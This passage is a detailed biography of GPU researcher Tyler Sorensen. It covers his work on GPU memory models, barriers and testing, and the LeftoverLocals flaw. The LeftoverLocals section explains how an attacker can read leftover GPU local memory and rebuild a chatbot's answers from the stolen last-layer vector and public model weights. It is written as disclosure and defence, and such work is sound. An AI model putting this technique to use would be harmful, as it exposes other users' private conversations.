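# Tyler Sorensen: GPU concurrency researcher and discoverer of LeftoverLocals

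## Career, collaborators and the problem he works on

Tyler Sorensen is an American computer scientist who studies concurrency, or how programs behave when many streams of computation run at once and share memory. Most of his work concerns graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that now run most machine learning. Outside his field, he is best known for LeftoverLocals, a security flaw that he and Heidy Khlaaf made public in January 2024. On some GPUs, the flaw let one program read data that another had left in the chip's memory, including a chatbot's answers.

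Sorensen is a Principal Researcher in RiSE, Microsoft Research's software engineering group, and an associate professor on leave from the University of California, Santa Cruz. He listed both posts on his home page in May 2026, and his profile for PLDI 2026, a programming languages conference, still listed both in July. Many other profiles are out of date and name his employer as Trail of Bits, the security company he worked for at the time of LeftoverLocals.

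### From Utah to Microsoft

Sorensen studied at Snow College, a community college in Utah, from 2008 to 2010, then moved to the University of Utah for bachelor's degrees in computer science and applied mathematics. Ganesh Gopalakrishnan, a professor there, introduced him to research, and his subject has changed little since. As a student he wrote a short paper, *Towards Shared Memory Consistency Models for GPUs*, with Gopalakrishnan, Jade Alglave of University College London (UCL) and Vinod Grover of the chip maker NVIDIA. It won the undergraduate research competition at a supercomputing conference in 2013. He stayed at Utah for a master's degree, and his thesis, *Testing and exposing weak graphics processing unit memory models* (2014), was on the same problem. He spent the summers of 2013 and 2014 in NVIDIA's compiler group, where Grover mentored him and he contributed to the company's internal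 rules for how its GPUs share memory.

Sorensen did his doctorate at Imperial College London under Alastair Donaldson, from autumn 2014 to autumn 2018 according to his *CV* (2024). Early conference pages, however, place him at University College London (UCL). His first PLDI profile gives UCL as his affiliation and links to a staff page there. *GPU Concurrency* (2015), by Alglave, Batty and colleagues, lists him at both UCL and Utah, and Donaldson at Imperial.

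The most likely explanation is that Sorensen started at UCL, where Alglave worked, and moved to Imperial in 2015, though this is an inference from indirect evidence. In a July 2015 talk, *Weak Memory Behaviors in GPUs Applications*, he named two supervisors, Donaldson and James Brotherston. His Imperial e-mail address in *Portable Inter-workgroup Barrier Synchronisation for GPUs* (Sorensen, Donaldson and colleagues, 2016) begins "t.sorensen15", and the number looks like the year he registered. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Inter-workgroup Barrier Synchronisation on Graphics Processing Units*, he thanked Brotherston, Richard Bornat and David Pym, who heads a research group at UCL, for helping him find his footing at Imperial.

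During his doctorate he worked at Microsoft twice. In spring 2016 he wrote parallel speech-decoding code for the service behind Cortana, the company's voice assistant, and in spring 2017 he interned at RiSE, where he worked on a parallel algorithm for neural networks. From July 2018 to June 2020 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton with Margaret Martonosi, a computer architect. He became an assistant professor at Santa Cruz in July 2020. In June 2023 he took a second job as a security researcher at Trail of Bits.

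No source gives the date Sorensen joined Microsoft permanently. His CV, last updated in February 2024, doesn't list the post. Neither does his July 2024 PLDI profile, but that is weak evidence because the profile also omits Trail of Bits, where he had started a year earlier. *Memory DisOrder* (Siddens, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a January paper he co-wrote, lists him under Microsoft Research. Two clues suggest he arrived earlier. He co-wrote *PEAK* (Tariq, Jangda and colleagues, 2025), which came out in December, with Microsoft researchers including Madan Musuvathi, one of his mentors from 2017. And according to the *CV* of one of his doctoral students, the student interned at RiSE from June to September 2025 on a project that became one of Sorensen's 2026 conference papers. A fair guess is that he joined in summer 2025 or somewhat earlier.

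His departure from Trail of Bits can also be dated only approximately. He still listed the job as current in February 2024. A footnote to his name in *Memory DisOrder* reads "Work performed while at Trail of Bits", which implies he had left by the time the paper appeared. It is unclear whether he left to join Microsoft or had left earlier.

### The people he works with

Donaldson is Sorensen's longest-standing collaborator on what GPU programs may assume. The two wrote about bugs that only appear when the hardware reorders memory operations, about making all the threads on a GPU wait for one another, and about which waiting threads a GPU will eventually run. John Wickerson, also at Imperial, contributed the formal work. He and Sorensen worked on a method for comparing two sets of memory rules automatically, which, by Sorensen's account, industry later used when it defined the rules for Vulkan,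 a widely used GPU standard. Alglave worked with Sorensen from the student paper onward and co-led the 2015 study of how real GPUs behave. The group had formed before Sorensen left Utah. Poetzl's April 2014 slides, *Testing GPU Memory Models*, already credited Alglave, Donaldson, Wickerson and Sorensen together.

Sorensen worked with Martonosi on the theory of testing memory behaviour and on simulators for machines that mix several kinds of processor. His closest co-author at Santa Cruz has been Reese Levine, who began a doctorate with him in 2020. Levine describes a research programme that tests whether GPUs and their compilers obey the published rules, and led the group's two main testing papers of 2023. Sorensen already knew Khlaaf, the co-author of LeftoverLocals, from his years at Imperial.

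Since July 2019, Sorensen has been an invited individual contributor to the Khronos Group, the industry consortium that maintains Vulkan and an older GPU standard, OpenCL. Most of the vendors whose chips he tests help write those standards, so he can report gaps he finds in the rules directly to the people who can fix them.

His largest grant as sole lead is a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation, worth $550,000 from August 2023 to July 2028. UC Santa Cruz calls these awards the foundation's most prestigious for early-career faculty. The project aims to build memory rules from modules that can be combined to describe a machine with several kinds of processor. Google has funded smaller projects on WebGPU, the browser standard that lets web pages run general programs on a GPU. One of these, a $60,000 grant for security research, started in June 2022, a year before Trail of Bits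 hired him. It funded research into whether an attacker could exploit code whose behaviour the standard leaves undefined.

### What a GPU does

A computer's main processor, the central processing unit (CPU), has a few complicated cores. Each is designed to run one stream of instructions, called a thread, as fast as possible. A GPU has far more units, each much simpler and slower, but together they get through much more work.

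A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. The CPU launches it and sets the number of threads. All the threads run the same code, and each uses its own number to find its share of the data. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, use matrix multiplication as an example. If the result has N columns, thread number g computes the cell in row g/N, rounded down, and column g mod N. It multiplies each entry in that row of the first matrix by the matching entry in that column of the second, then adds the products and stores the sum. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices this way takes 16,777,216 threads.

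No GPU can hold that many threads at once, so the CPU also divides them into workgroups, 16,384 workgroups of 1,024 threads each in this example. The hardware runs as many workgroups as it has room for and starts others as those finish. All the threads in a workgroup run on the same block of hardware, called a compute unit. A GPU has anywhere from a handful of compute units to a hundred or more.

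This division determines which memory threads can share. Each compute unit has a small, fast local memory that only threads in the same workgroup can share. Threads in different workgroups have to communicate through global memory, which is slower but accessible to every thread. The AMD chips that Sorensen described in his thesis had 64 kilobytes of local memory per compute unit, and one of the cards had 4 gigabytes of global memory. (CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, calls local memory "shared memory" and workgroups "blocks".) Programmers cannot rely on local memory keeping data from one kernel to the next, but that rule does not by itself require the hardware to erase the data, and LeftoverLocals exposed this gap.

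In the matrix example, the threads work independently of each other, as they do in most traditional GPU programs. Sorensen has been interested in programs whose threads pass data to each other. In a search through a road network, for instance, one thread finds a new junction and another continues the search from there. To write such a program, the programmer needs to know exactly when a value that one thread has written becomes visible to another.

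### Message passing

A memory consistency model defines which values a read may return when several threads use the same memory. Programming languages such as C++ have one, and so do processor architectures such as x86 and Arm.

Most people new to parallel programming unknowingly assume that the steps of all the threads are shuffled together into one sequence, with each thread's own steps staying in order. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport named this sequential consistency. Mainstream CPUs and GPUs do not provide it, because they run faster if they can carry out some memory operations out of order. They normally keep the order of operations on the same location, so a thread running alone produces the expected results, and the reordering is visible only when another thread accesses the same memory.

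Researchers detect reordering with litmus tests, tiny parallel programs whose final values show whether it happened. The most common one in Sorensen's work is message passing, which uses two memory locations, x and y, that both start at 0.

- Thread 0 writes 1 to x (step a), then writes 1 to y (step b).
- Thread 1 reads y (step c), then reads x (step d).

x is like a message, and y is like a flag that means "the message is ready". The four steps can be ordered in only six ways that keep a before b and c before d, and these lead to three results.

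| Order of steps | Value read from y | Value read from x |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1 | 1 |
| a, c, b, d; a, c, d, b; c, a, b, d; or c, a, d, b | 0 | 1 |
| c, d, a, b | 0 | 0 |

The missing result is y = 1 with x = 0, where the flag is up but the message is not there. No shuffle can produce it. If thread 1 read y = 1, then b came before c. Since a comes before b and d comes after c, the write to x must have come before the read of x, and that read should have returned 1. If it returned 0, either thread 0's writes or thread 1's reads took effect out of program order, and the test doesn't show which. Sorensen and his co-authors call such a result a weak memory behaviour.

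Other litmus tests arrange reads and writes differently to detect other reorderings. In store buffering, each thread writes to one location and then reads the location the other thread writes to. If both reads return 0, at least one thread's read took effect before its own earlier write.

These results are uncommon but not extremely rare. In his 2015 talk, Sorensen cited measurements by Alglave and colleagues on an Arm processor, the Tegra 2, in which the forbidden-looking result of message passing appeared 41 million times in 5 billion runs, a little under 1% of the time.

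### Why a missing rule produces bugs

Ordinary software uses message passing with, for example, a buffer of a thousand computed numbers in place of x. One thread fills the buffer and sets a flag, and another waits for the flag and then reads the buffer. If the hardware reorders these operations, the second thread reads stale data and the program keeps running with wrong numbers.

Programmers can prevent this problem in languages that define rules for it. OpenCL 2.0 lets them mark the write to the flag as a "release" and the read of the flag as an "acquire". If the acquire returns the value that the release wrote, everything the first thread wrote before setting the flag is visible to the second thread after the acquire. The compiler and the chip must guarantee this, even if they reorder other operations.

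For much of the 2010s, many GPUs came with no such guarantee. Alglave and colleagues found the specifications of the time inconclusive and wrote that programmers "often rely on folklore assumptions". Without a written rule on whether the chip may reorder a program's memory accesses, it is unclear whether a stale read is a bug in the program or in the chip.

Sorensen ran into this himself when the NVIDIA and Arm GPUs in his doctoral experiments did not support the OpenCL 2.0 rules, so he had to write his own versions of the operations that depend on them. For NVIDIA, he could draw on earlier tests of the chips. For Arm, he conceded that he had no proof or rigorous testing and was relying on a cautious design and the absence of problems so far.

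That is little comfort, because these bugs are hard to detect. In the 2015 talk he took a faulty program for computing a dot product, a basic operation in numerical software, and ran it repeatedly for an hour on an NVIDIA Titan, at about two seconds a run. It gave no wrong answers. He then ran it for another hour with extra threads repeatedly accessing unrelated parts of the memory, and it failed 396 times.

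## Finding out how GPUs order memory and schedule threads

When Sorensen began his research, the only reliable way to learn how a GPU orders memory was to measure it. For *GPU Concurrency*, Alglave and colleagues extended a CPU litmus test generator to GPUs. They ran 10,930 tests on NVIDIA chips, 100,000 times each. They ran only a couple of dozen tests on AMD chips, where the software gave them less control over the code that reached the chip. The eight chips they tested dated from 2008 to 2014, and all but the oldest, NVIDIA's GTX 280, showed weak memory behaviours.

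On the NVIDIA chips, the tests revealed nothing unless the researchers disturbed the hardware while the tests ran. In 100,000 undisturbed runs of the message-passing test on a GTX Titan, the flag was never set with the message missing. This happened 4,347 times when the researchers used extra threads to keep the memory system busy, started the two test threads together, and had the tool vary which threads ran the test.

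Several results contradicted programmers' assumptions or NVIDIA's documentation. A thread that reads the same location twice should not get the new value and then the old one, yet this happened in 11,642 of 100,000 runs on a GTX 540m. Programmers normally restore order with a fence, an instruction that makes a thread's earlier memory operations take effect before its later ones. On a Tesla C2075, under the compiler's default settings, even the strongest fence did not work reliably. NVIDIA's manual suggested that marking accesses as "volatile" would give sequential consistency in local memory, but this failed on four of the five chips tested.

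The paper lists ten such problems in hardware, compilers and published code. It also proposes a formal model of NVIDIA's hardware that allows every behaviour the team had seen.

### The faulty lock in a textbook

One of the ten problems was in *CUDA by Example*, an NVIDIA programming book. The book gives code for a lock, which lets only one thread at a time into a section of a program. The lock is a number in memory, 0 when free and 1 when taken. A thread takes the lock by repeatedly trying to swap a 0 for a 1, and releases it by writing 0 back. Both steps are atomic, meaning no other thread can interfere halfway through.

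The book uses this lock in a dot product, where each workgroup adds its partial sum to a shared total. Suppose the total is 0, workgroup A has a partial sum of 10 and holds the lock, and workgroup B has a partial sum of 5 and is waiting. The answer should be 15, but the following can happen.

1. A reads the total, 0, adds 10 and sends the result to memory.
2. A writes 0 to the lock to release it. The chip lets this write take effect before the write to the total.
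3. B finds the lock free and takes it.
4. B reads the total, which is still 0, adds 5 and writes 5.
5. A's delayed write arrives, and the total becomes 10.

B's contribution is lost, although the two workgroups never held the lock at the same time. The atomic operations protect the lock itself but do not order the memory accesses around it. Two fences fix this, one just after a thread takes the lock and one just before the thread releases it.

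Alglave and colleagues reduced the lock to a litmus test and counted how often a thread that had properly taken it read an old value. In 100,000 runs, this happened 512 times on the GTX Titan and 748 times on AMD's Radeon HD 7970, but never on the GTX 540m or the GTX 750. Even long testing on either of the last two could have missed the bug. After the team reported the problem, NVIDIA said in a published correction that the code needed fences.

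Other published code had similar faults. A queue for sharing work between workgroups could lose tasks, and a lock in a database system could let a thread read a value that the next holder of the lock had yet to write. Sorensen and three co-authors also demonstrated the textbook bug in a humorous way. According to *Papers in Markdown*, a collection of summaries on his website, they ran the text of a short 2015 paper through a GPU cipher program that used the book's lock, and printed the corrupted result.

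### Making rare bugs frequent

Litmus tests show what a chip can do, but not whether that behavior causes errors in real programs. Sorensen and Donaldson studied this in *Exposing Errors Related to Weak Memory in GPU Applications* (2016). They wanted a method that required no knowledge of how a program's threads communicate.

Their method adds extra workgroups that repeatedly read and write a separate area of memory. These never touch the program's own data, so they cannot introduce a wrong answer that was not already possible. They only make the reorderings more likely. How well this works depends heavily on the details, and the two researchers used nearly half a billion short test runs to tune three of them for each chip:

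- **Where to apply the stress.** Memory turned out to behave in patches of 32 or 64 words, depending on the chip. Any location in a patch worked about as well as any other, but some patches had no effect at all.
- **Which operations to repeat.** Mixtures of reads and writes did best. On the GTX Titan, the chosen sequence was a read, two writes and a read.
- **How many patches to stress at once.** The best number was two on every chip.

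Tuning took between about 29 and 70 hours per chip. Sorensen and Donaldson then ran ten applications on seven NVIDIA GPUs, testing each of the 70 combinations for an hour. Three of the applications were versions of others in the set with the fences removed. Errors appeared in 3 combinations without stress and in 55 with the tuned stress. In 43 of those 55, more than 5% of the runs had errors. The better of two simpler, untuned kinds of stress exposed errors in 13 combinations.

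Two of the bugs were new. One was in a task manager for GPUs, and the other was in a simulation of bodies moving under gravity, whose programmers had included some fences but not enough. The developers of both programs acknowledged the errors.

The same set-up can suggest repairs. It starts with a fence after every memory access and removes fences as long as the program still runs correctly under stress. For the textbook's dot product on a Tesla K20, this left one fence, at the point where the earlier study had found by hand that a fence was missing. That fence added less than 3% to the running time, compared with 145% for fences everywhere. Sorensen and Donaldson warned that the method doesn't guarantee a correct repair, since NVIDIA had no agreed memory model to check the result against. The method can remove a fence that the program needs if the stress doesn't trigger the bug.

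### A barrier for the whole GPU

A program whose threads communicate depends both on memory order and on whether a thread that others are waiting for will ever run. Sorensen's doctoral thesis approaches the scheduling question through the global barrier, a point in a program where every thread on the GPU waits until all the others have arrived. A search through a road network might use a barrier after each round, so that no thread starts the next round with old distances.

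GPU languages provided a barrier for the threads of one workgroup but not for all workgroups together, because a barrier across workgroups could make a program hang. Suppose a GPU has room for four workgroups at a time and a kernel has six. Workgroups 0 to 3 start, reach the barrier and wait for 4 and 5. But 4 and 5 can start only when one of the first four finishes, and none of those can finish until 4 and 5 reach the barrier.

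The GPU could break this deadlock by pausing a waiting workgroup and starting another. But it would have to save the working state of up to 1,024 threads and the workgroup's local memory, which is slow, so vendors have not wanted to guarantee it. The safe alternative is to end the kernel at each barrier and have the CPU launch a new one. This takes extra time, and the program loses whatever it kept in local memory.

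In their 2016 paper on barriers, Sorensen and colleagues tried an existing global barrier on eight GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Arm. It hung on all eight with 1,024 workgroups and on six with 128, but it worked on all of them with two workgroups. On a later NVIDIA card, a Titan X, at most 56 workgroups could use a global barrier.

The number of workgroups that a GPU can run at once varies with the kernel as well as the chip, so it is hard for a programmer to know how many to launch. An AMD Radeon R9 with 28 compute units held 896 small workgroups at once, but only 48 if each used as much local memory as the chip allowed. On Intel's chips, the reported number of compute units could be higher than the number of workgroups that fitted, and a program that launched one workgroup per reported unit would then hang.

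The team solved this by having the workgroups count themselves when the kernel starts. One thread from each workgroup performs two steps, and a lock lets only one thread at a time do either step.

1. If the poll is open, the workgroup takes the next number and adds one to the count. If the poll is closed, the workgroup exits at once.
2. A workgroup that has a number comes back to the lock and closes the poll, unless another has already done so. It then starts the real work.

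In the example, workgroups 0 to 3 are on the chip and queue for the lock. They take the numbers 0 to 3, which brings the count to four. Workgroup 0 then takes the lock again and closes the poll. The four workgroups divide the work of all six between them and can use barriers any number of times. When they finish, workgroups 4 and 5 start, find the poll closed and exit.

This is safe because no workgroup can get past the second step while the poll is open. Every workgroup in the count must therefore have started before any of them left, so they were all on the chip together. The argument depends on one assumption about the hardware, that once a workgroup starts, it keeps getting turns until it finishes. Sorensen and colleagues called this occupancy-bound execution. No standard guaranteed it, but all eight GPUs appeared to provide it.

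The count can be too low but never too high. If workgroup 0 finished both steps before the others reached the lock, it would do all the work alone. A fair lock, which serves threads in order of arrival, largely prevents this because workgroup 0 has to queue behind the others before it can close the poll. On a GTX 980 with 512 places, the protocol found all 512 with a fair lock, but an average of only 25 with a lock that any waiting thread might win. Across 32 combinations of chip and kernel, the protocol with the fair lock found every place in 30 and more than 95% of them in the other two.

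Whether the barrier made programs faster depended on the chip. Compared with returning to the CPU each time, it sped up four graph-processing programs by an average of 36% on one Intel GPU, made little difference on NVIDIA's, and slowed most of them down on Arm's. Sorensen and others found stronger evidence for using a global barrier in a larger 2019 study of 306 combinations of program, input and GPU. It significantly sped up 57% of them and more than doubled the speed of 20%.

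### Which workgroups are sure to run

The barrier worked because of how GPUs happened to behave, and a vendor could change that at any time. A forward progress guarantee would turn the behaviour into a promise. In a 2018 paper, Sorensen, Hugues Evrard of Google and Donaldson compared several guarantees that a standard might adopt, and Sorensen, Salvador and colleagues (2021) tested three of them in *Specifying and Testing GPU Workgroup Progress Models*:

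- **Occupancy-bound execution** promises turns to every workgroup that has started.
- **The HSA model**, named after an industry standard called Heterogeneous System Architecture, promises turns only to the lowest-numbered workgroup that has not finished.
- **Linear occupancy-bound execution** promises turns to every workgroup that has started and to every workgroup with a lower number than one that has started.

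Small programs show how these differ. The table gives the programs that are certain to finish under each model.

| Program | Occupancy-bound | HSA | Linear occupancy-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workgroups 0 and 1 take turns with a lock | Yes | No | Yes |
| Workgroup 1 waits for a signal from workgroup 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Workgroup 0 waits for a signal from workgroup 1 | No | No | No |

In the first row, the HSA model fails because workgroup 1 might take the lock and then get no more turns, leaving workgroup 0 waiting forever. In the second, occupancy-bound execution fails because workgroup 1 might start first and workgroup 0 might never start. The linear model handles both cases, and it fits a GPU that starts workgroups in numerical order and never interrupts them. The 2018 paper had suggested that GPUs of the time followed this model.

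To check, Sorensen and colleagues automatically generated 483 tiny programs and used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible execution, to work out which ones must finish under each model. They ran the programs on eight GPUs from NVIDIA, Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and Arm, often with tens of thousands of workgroups at once, and assumed that any program that timed out would never finish. They stopped testing AMD GPUs because hung tests sometimes forced them to reboot the machine. For comparison, they also ran the programs on an eight-core CPU, where every test finished even with 800 threads.

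Under the linear model, 122 of the programs should always finish. Six of the GPUs finished all 122, but the other two, the Apple A12 in an iPad Air and the Arm Mali-G77 in a Samsung Galaxy S20, hung on the same 11. The A12 hung every time on ten of the programs, and the Mali hung on more than half of the runs of each. The 2018 suggestion was therefore wrong for at least these two chips.

None of the 483 programs revealed a violation of either weaker model, so the team suggested that a standard could require one of those and make the linear model optional. But a further test from Apple engineers, in which many threads competed for a lock, showed that both the A12 and the newer A14 violated occupancy-bound execution. That is the more serious result, because the safety of the 2016 barrier depends on that assumption. On those chips in 2021, even workgroups that had counted themselves correctly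 were not guaranteed another turn to run.

The gap in the standards remained after the study. *GPUForwardProgress*, a set of model-checking contest problems that grew out of this work, describes GPU programming as generally lacking these guarantees. Programs that need workgroups to wait for each other must include a slower fallback.

### Testing the tests

By about 2020, more GPU standards included written memory models, and researchers moved from finding out how chips behave to checking whether they conform to the standards. This is harder to test, because a weak memory behaviour is a fault only if the standard forbids it, and forbidden outcomes are extremely rare. If a million runs turn up no violation, the chip may be correct, or the test may not be sensitive enough to expose a violation. Researchers also cannot compare two tests by counting violations, because both counts will usually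 be zero.

In *Foundations of Empirical Memory Consistency Testing* (2020), Kirkham, Sorensen and colleagues re-examined earlier stress-testing work and found that many results were hard to reproduce and that much of the testing time was wasted. They also found stress settings that lost only 12% of their effectiveness when moved between GPUs from different vendors, which reduces the need for days of tuning on each chip. Running a set of OpenCL 2.0 tests under stress, they discovered a bug in Intel's compiler, and Sorensen's CV links to Intel's patch. On the two other GPUs in the study, they used mutation testing, a software engineering technique in which researchers plant artificial faults and count how many the tests catch.

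Levine, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a full method on that idea in *MC Mutants*. They could not plant faults in the chips, so they altered the litmus tests. In the message-passing test, for example, release and acquire operations forbid a thread from seeing the flag raised but the message missing. Removing those operations makes that outcome legal, and the altered test behaves as the original would on a chip that ignored them. Many chips will eventually produce the outcome. A set-up that cannot provoke it in the altered test would have little chance of catching a faulty chip. The researchers could therefore score each set-up by the share of altered tests in which the outcome appeared, even on hardware with no known bugs.

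The team used the score as a target for improving the tests. Earlier methods ran one or a few copies of a litmus test at a time. The team's method fills the GPU with copies that run in parallel and stress each other, which made it about a thousand times faster. The researchers could also set a time limit and a confidence level, and in their evaluation 64 seconds per test was enough.

The method exposed two bugs in implementations of WebGPU. Levine (2024), in slides for a Vulkan conference, identified them as a message-passing failure on AMD GPUs and a failure to keep accesses to a single memory location in order on an Intel GPU in a MacBook. The AMD bug was in a compiler. UC Santa Cruz's *Computer engineering research prompts bug fixes, updates to major GPU frameworks* reports that AMD confirmed and fixed it, and that the discovery led to a change in WebGPU itself. The method then became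 part of the standard's official conformance suite, which browser makers use to test their implementations. This probably has the widest practical reach of Sorensen's academic work up to 2023, because it checks browsers that the general public uses.

Even a test with a perfect score cannot prove that a chip obeys its specification. One forbidden outcome proves a violation, but a clean result means only that the set-up found no fault on that device, with that driver, in the time available. The linear progress model looked right in 2018 but failed three years later, when the team tried different chips and a new way of placing the tests on them.

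Earlier studies of GPU memory behaviour had tested only a handful of devices, partly because the tools were hard to install. *GPUHarbor* (Levine, Cho and colleagues, 2023) put the tests on a web page and in an Android app so that anyone could run them and send in the results. The team collected data from 106 devices by seven vendors, at least ten times as many devices as any earlier study. The 106 devices included 58 distinct models. In nearly 400 billion test runs, weak memory behaviours appeared about 35 million times, or roughly once in 11,000 runs.

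Two new bugs appeared in the data, one on an embedded Arm GPU and one on an embedded NVIDIA GPU. On average, AMD's GPUs also produced 25.3 times as many weak behaviours as Intel's. WebGPU allows these behaviours, so AMD's chips are no less correct, but a programmer who forgets a fence may never notice on an Intel laptop, while users with AMD hardware get wrong answers.

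## LeftoverLocals: reading a chatbot's answers from GPU memory

In the summer of 2023, soon after he joined Trail of Bits, Sorensen discovered that some GPUs did not clear their local memory between kernels. The next program could read what the last one had left there, even if the two belonged to different users. He wrote up the flaw with Heidy Khlaaf, the company's engineering director for AI and machine learning assurance, and they named it LeftoverLocals. It is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2023-4969. Trail of Bits published the first full account in a January 2024 blog post, *LeftoverLocals*.

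### How data gets left behind

When several programs share a GPU, it usually runs one program's kernel to the end before starting a kernel from another. Most kernels finish so quickly that nobody notices the wait.

Suppose a victim's kernel copies some numbers into local memory, works on them and finishes, and an attacker's kernel then runs on the same compute units. A normal kernel writes its own data to local memory before reading from it, but the attacker's kernel reads first and gets the victim's numbers if the GPU has not erased them. Reading memory that a program has not yet written to is undefined behaviour, meaning that the programming standards do not specify the result. The GPUs neither blocked nor logged these reads, so a victim had almost no way to detect the theft.

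Sorensen tested for the flaw with two small programs, a writer and a listener. The writer fills local memory with a recognisable number, such as 123. The listener copies whatever is already in local memory into global memory, where the CPU can search it for 123. The two programs run repeatedly as different users, or as different apps on a phone. If 123 reliably appears in the listener's copy, the GPU is vulnerable.

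### From leftover numbers to text

The researchers attacked a chatbot to show that the leak mattered. The victim and the attacker shared a computer with an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop graphics card. The victim ran a version of WizardLM, a public language model with 7 billion parameters, in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running such models.

The card has 84 compute units, each with 64 KB (65,536 bytes) of local memory, so an attacker can read at most 5,505,024 bytes, or about 5.5 MB, after any one kernel. The model has 33 layers, each of which multiplies matrices on the GPU. An attacker who read local memory after every layer could collect 33 times as much, or about 181 MB. The researchers gave this as the figure for one query, though it corresponds to a single pass through the model. A language model makes a pass for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so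 an attacker has many chances to read leaked data during a long answer.

The weights and inputs of many single layers run to hundreds of megabytes, so even 181 MB is only a fraction of the data involved, and the attacker cannot copy the whole computation. Sorensen and Khlaaf explained in *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a paper version of the blog post, that the attack gets around this limit in two steps.

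1. The attacker works out which model the victim is running. About half of the leaked data consists of weights, or some 80 MB per pass. If the model is public, the attacker can match these against published models and download the complete weights.
2. The attacker waits for the input to the model's last layer, and uses the downloaded weights to repeat that layer's calculation.

The model's last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and a high score makes a token likely to come next. The layer's input is a vector, which is a list of the model's internal numbers, and its weights include one row of numbers for each token. To get a token's score, the model multiplies that token's row by the vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

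Take a made-up model with a vocabulary of three words and an input vector of (2, 1).

| Word | Weights (public) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2×1 + 1×0 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 3) | 2×0 + 1×3 | 3 |
| fish | (1, 2) | 2×1 + 1×2 | 4 |

The most likely next word is "fish". Anyone who has the public weights and steals the two numbers in the vector can do the same calculation and get the same answer. Those two numbers are the output of the earlier layers, so the attacker does not need to run those layers.

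Sorensen (2024) gave the real sizes in *LeftoverLocals*, a talk at the security conference BSidesSF. The last layer's weights form a table of 32,001 rows and 4,096 columns, about 131 million numbers, far too many to steal from local memory. The vector has only 4,096 numbers, which take up 16 KB even at four bytes each and fit easily in the local memory of one compute unit.

The attacker could repeat the second step for each token to follow the answer as the model produced it. Most of the copied text was readable, but it contained errors. If the attacker's kernel ran at the wrong moment, a token went missing or appeared twice, and if the attacker mistook other data for the vector, the result was junk. Sometimes the stolen vector was slightly corrupted and gave a related word, such as "Facebook" in place of another name. According to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *A Flaw In Millions of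 Apple, AMD, and Qualcomm GPUs Could Expose AI Data*, the victim in the demonstration asked about WIRED magazine, and the attacker had most of the reply within seconds.

### Which GPUs leaked

Sorensen and Khlaaf reported tests on 11 devices from seven vendors, although their tables list 14. They found leaks on all eight devices with Apple, AMD or Qualcomm GPUs.

| GPU vendor | Devices in the tables | Did the listener find the writer's data? |
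|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (third generation), MacBook Air (M2) | Yes |
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, Radeon RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | Yes |
| Qualcomm | Two Android phones | Yes |
| Arm | Two Google Pixel phones and a Samsung tablet | No, but it found other non-zero data |
| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | No |
| Intel | One small desktop computer | No |
| Imagination | One Motorola phone | No |

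Arm examined the unexplained data and told CERT/CC, the US centre that coordinated the disclosure, that it came from the listener's own process. The tests covered only one device each from NVIDIA, Intel and Imagination, so a clean result did not rule out a leak on a vendor's other GPUs. Google later saw the leak on other Imagination GPUs, and Imagination issued a fix. NVIDIA confirmed that its products were safe. Intel never replied, so there is less evidence that its GPUs are safe.

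### Four months of disclosure

Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023, and CERT/CC began contacting vendors with a provisional publication date of 11 December. AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the report within a week. The Khronos Group received the report on 22 September and put the researchers in touch with people at several of the vendors. In their write-up, Sorensen and Khlaaf disclosed his Google-sponsored membership of the group.

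In November, vendors asked for more time, and Trail of Bits moved publication to 16 January 2024, giving vendors 125 days instead of the usual 90. CERT/CC tried several times to reach Apple, which did not reply until 13 January. Google sent its news about Imagination the next day. Microsoft told CERT/CC that it considered the behaviour "by design" and closed its case.

### The fixes

In principle, the GPU only has to erase local memory whenever a kernel ends, and Trail of Bits found that NVIDIA's and Intel's GPUs seemed to do so already. Mesa, an open-source driver for AMD GPUs, also erased local memory, but it used a separate kernel to do it, so an attacker's kernel could run between the victim's kernel and the one that did the erasing. To be safe, a GPU has to run a kernel and erase its local memory as a single step.

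Programmers can also protect themselves by having every kernel overwrite its local memory with zeros before it finishes. Few are in a position to do this, because most of the GPU code they use is deep inside other people's libraries. A compiler may also remove the instructions that write the zeros, because nothing reads them.

**AMD** was the slowest of the vendors to produce a fix. It first promised optional protections for March 2024 and began to release them in May. AMD's security bulletin, *GPU Memory Leaks*, describes the protection as a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears the GPU's registers between them. An administrator has to enable the mode, and AMD expects it to slow down machines on which several programs would otherwise share the GPU. In the bulletin's latest revision, dated 18 July 2025, the Windows drivers for several older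 families of cards, including the RX 5000 and 6000 series, were still due for release that October, more than two years after AMD had acknowledged the report.

The latest driver alone therefore does not protect an AMD machine, because the owner also has to know about the mode and accept the loss of speed.

**Apple** built fixes into its M3 and A17 processors, which came out in late 2023. When the researchers retested older devices on 10 January 2024, the iPad Air appeared to have a fix, but the M2 MacBook Air still leaked data. Apple did not tell them which other devices it had patched, and in its statement to CERT/CC it mentioned only the two new processors. Sorensen still described the M2 as vulnerable in his talk that spring.

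**Qualcomm** issued a firmware patch for some of its devices in January 2024. Phone owners had to wait for their phone's manufacturer to pass it on, and Trail of Bits warned that other Qualcomm devices might still be vulnerable. Qualcomm does not appear to have published a bulletin on the flaw. Google included protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs in the ChromeOS versions it released on the day of the disclosure.

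**Imagination** released a fix to its customers in December 2023. An entry dated 13 June 2025 in Imagination Technologies' *GPU Driver Vulnerabilities* describes that fix as incomplete and announces several further changes to the company's drivers and firmware. So for about 18 months, device makers who had installed the original fix were less protected than they had reason to think.

### How serious was it?

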